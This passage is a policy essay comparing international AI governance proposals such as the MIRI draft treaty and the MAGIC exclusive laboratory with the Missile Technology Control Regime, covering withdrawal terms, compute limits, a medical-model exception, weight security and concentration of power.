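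The proposals differ most on the terms for leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Finke recommends four months' notice and no such requirement. He imagines that a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a longer notice period could lose their lead before they were free to respond.

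Scher and colleagues' rule is meant for a state that leaves the agreement, while Finke's is meant for a rival that never joined. A state confident of its lead might accept MIRI's terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing in advance to give up its chip industry if it left. Either could stop complying, and the only remaining remedy would be force against a nuclear power.

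### A medical model above the limit

Suppose a member state wants to train a medical model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The estimate from the usual formula is

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3×10^24 operations

or three times the limit that both MAGIC and MIRI suggest.

The MAGIC paper says that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, "would remain unaffected", but it also bans every training run outside MAGIC that exceeds the compute limit. If the first statement governs, the state can go ahead by calling its model narrow. If the second does, only MAGIC may train the model, and the state has to ask it to. MAGIC might agree, since its first products are supposed to be scientific and medical.

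Under the MIRI draft, a state would ask the director-general for an exception for medical technology. It would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Technical staff would examine patient records under supervision. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the training run in writing. If early versions of the model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could halt training.

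The decision should depend on what the 5 trillion tokens are. If they come from scans and the model can only mark tumours on an image, it is hard to see how anyone could adapt it for hacking or chemistry. If they are mostly ordinary text with medical journals added, the state is asking to build a general-purpose model for use in hospitals. The same weights would also produce answers about viruses or computer networks. The MTCR has long treated satellite launchers as missiles because the same rocket can serve either purpose, and the general-purpose model should be treated the same way.

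The state may not need the exception. It could take a freely available model with 70 billion parameters and train it further on medical text. MIRI's limit for such training, 10^23 FLOP, allows

10^23 ÷ (6 × 7×10^10) ≈ 240 billion tokens

and the state could use a tenth of that, 24 billion tokens, without even asking for approval. The abstracts of all the articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research, probably come to around 10 billion. An official could reasonably refuse the general-purpose model and point the state to this alternative.

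The conditions for the scan-reading model could follow those for a Category I export. The state would promise not to retrain the model for another purpose or pass it on without consent. Since a promise does little to protect a file, the weights should also stay in a monitored facility, where hospitals would send scans and get results back. The director-general would have to publish the reasons for the approval in some detail, because the next applicant would surely cite it, just as the disputed Black Shaheen sale became the precedent for a later one.

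### Weights are easy to copy

A 100-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card and can be sent over the internet. Critics can fairly ask how a system designed for missiles could control such a model.

The objection is strong against export controls on weights, which have to stop every copy. It is weaker against a limit on training, because training needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The best argument for restricting training instead of exports is that a model nobody has trained can't be copied. For the same reason, an agreement would lose much of its value if it came after developers had trained and released dangerous models.

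But an exclusive laboratory would train such models itself, and a single theft could end its monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut MAGIC off from the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups and restrict where they can work after they leave. They also recognise that its safety research could leak. A method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would make the largest existing models much stronger if applied to them. They concede that several coordinated laboratories might make faster progress than one, though each would be another target for theft.

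### Most uses are civilian

Hardly anyone outside governments and space companies has a use for a Category I missile. General-purpose AI is a commercial product with a huge number of users, and a ban on improving it would deprive them of some benefit every year. The usual reply is that people could keep using existing models, and that specialised work on medicine, materials or self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues accept that people would still give up real benefits under their agreement, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss.

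That reply depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and governments that doubt it have no reason to give up the benefits. In a note about his proposal for speeding up helpful AI, Forethought's MacAskill suggests it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous abilities to gain more from helpful ones, since some of these might reduce the danger. A long halt would also become harder to defend to voters as the unused benefits grew, a pressure the MTCR's partners never faced over missiles.

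### One developer would hold too much power

The most serious objection to MAGIC is that its success could concentrate power. If AI can do most work better than people can, whoever controls the only advanced system could dominate every government. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government.

Scher and colleagues reply to a similar objection that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument for a halt, under which nobody would have superintelligence, but a much weaker one for an exclusive developer, which would concentrate the same power in an international body. That body would presumably have more oversight than a company, but no competitor could check it.

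MAGIC would have broad membership and give every member a share of the benefits. But Hausenloy and colleagues expect security to require limiting the most advanced research to some members. The rest would have to trust reports from a laboratory they could not enter. Poorer states have made similar complaints about the MTCR for decades. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that AI controls built into hardware could leave the Global South with a verification system that it "can use but cannot govern".

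MacAskill and Hadshar would make the project's governance explicitly temporary and give countries outside it large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. A temporary arrangement is sensible, but somebody has to be able to end it. The members could keep that power by holding the chips in several countries, each able to switch off the chips it holds. Scher and colleagues mention a similar mechanism, in which the United States and China could disable each other's chip clusters, to discourage withdrawal. Such a mechanism might be more useful as a check on the exclusive developer, provided the members installed it before the project had anything worth seizing.
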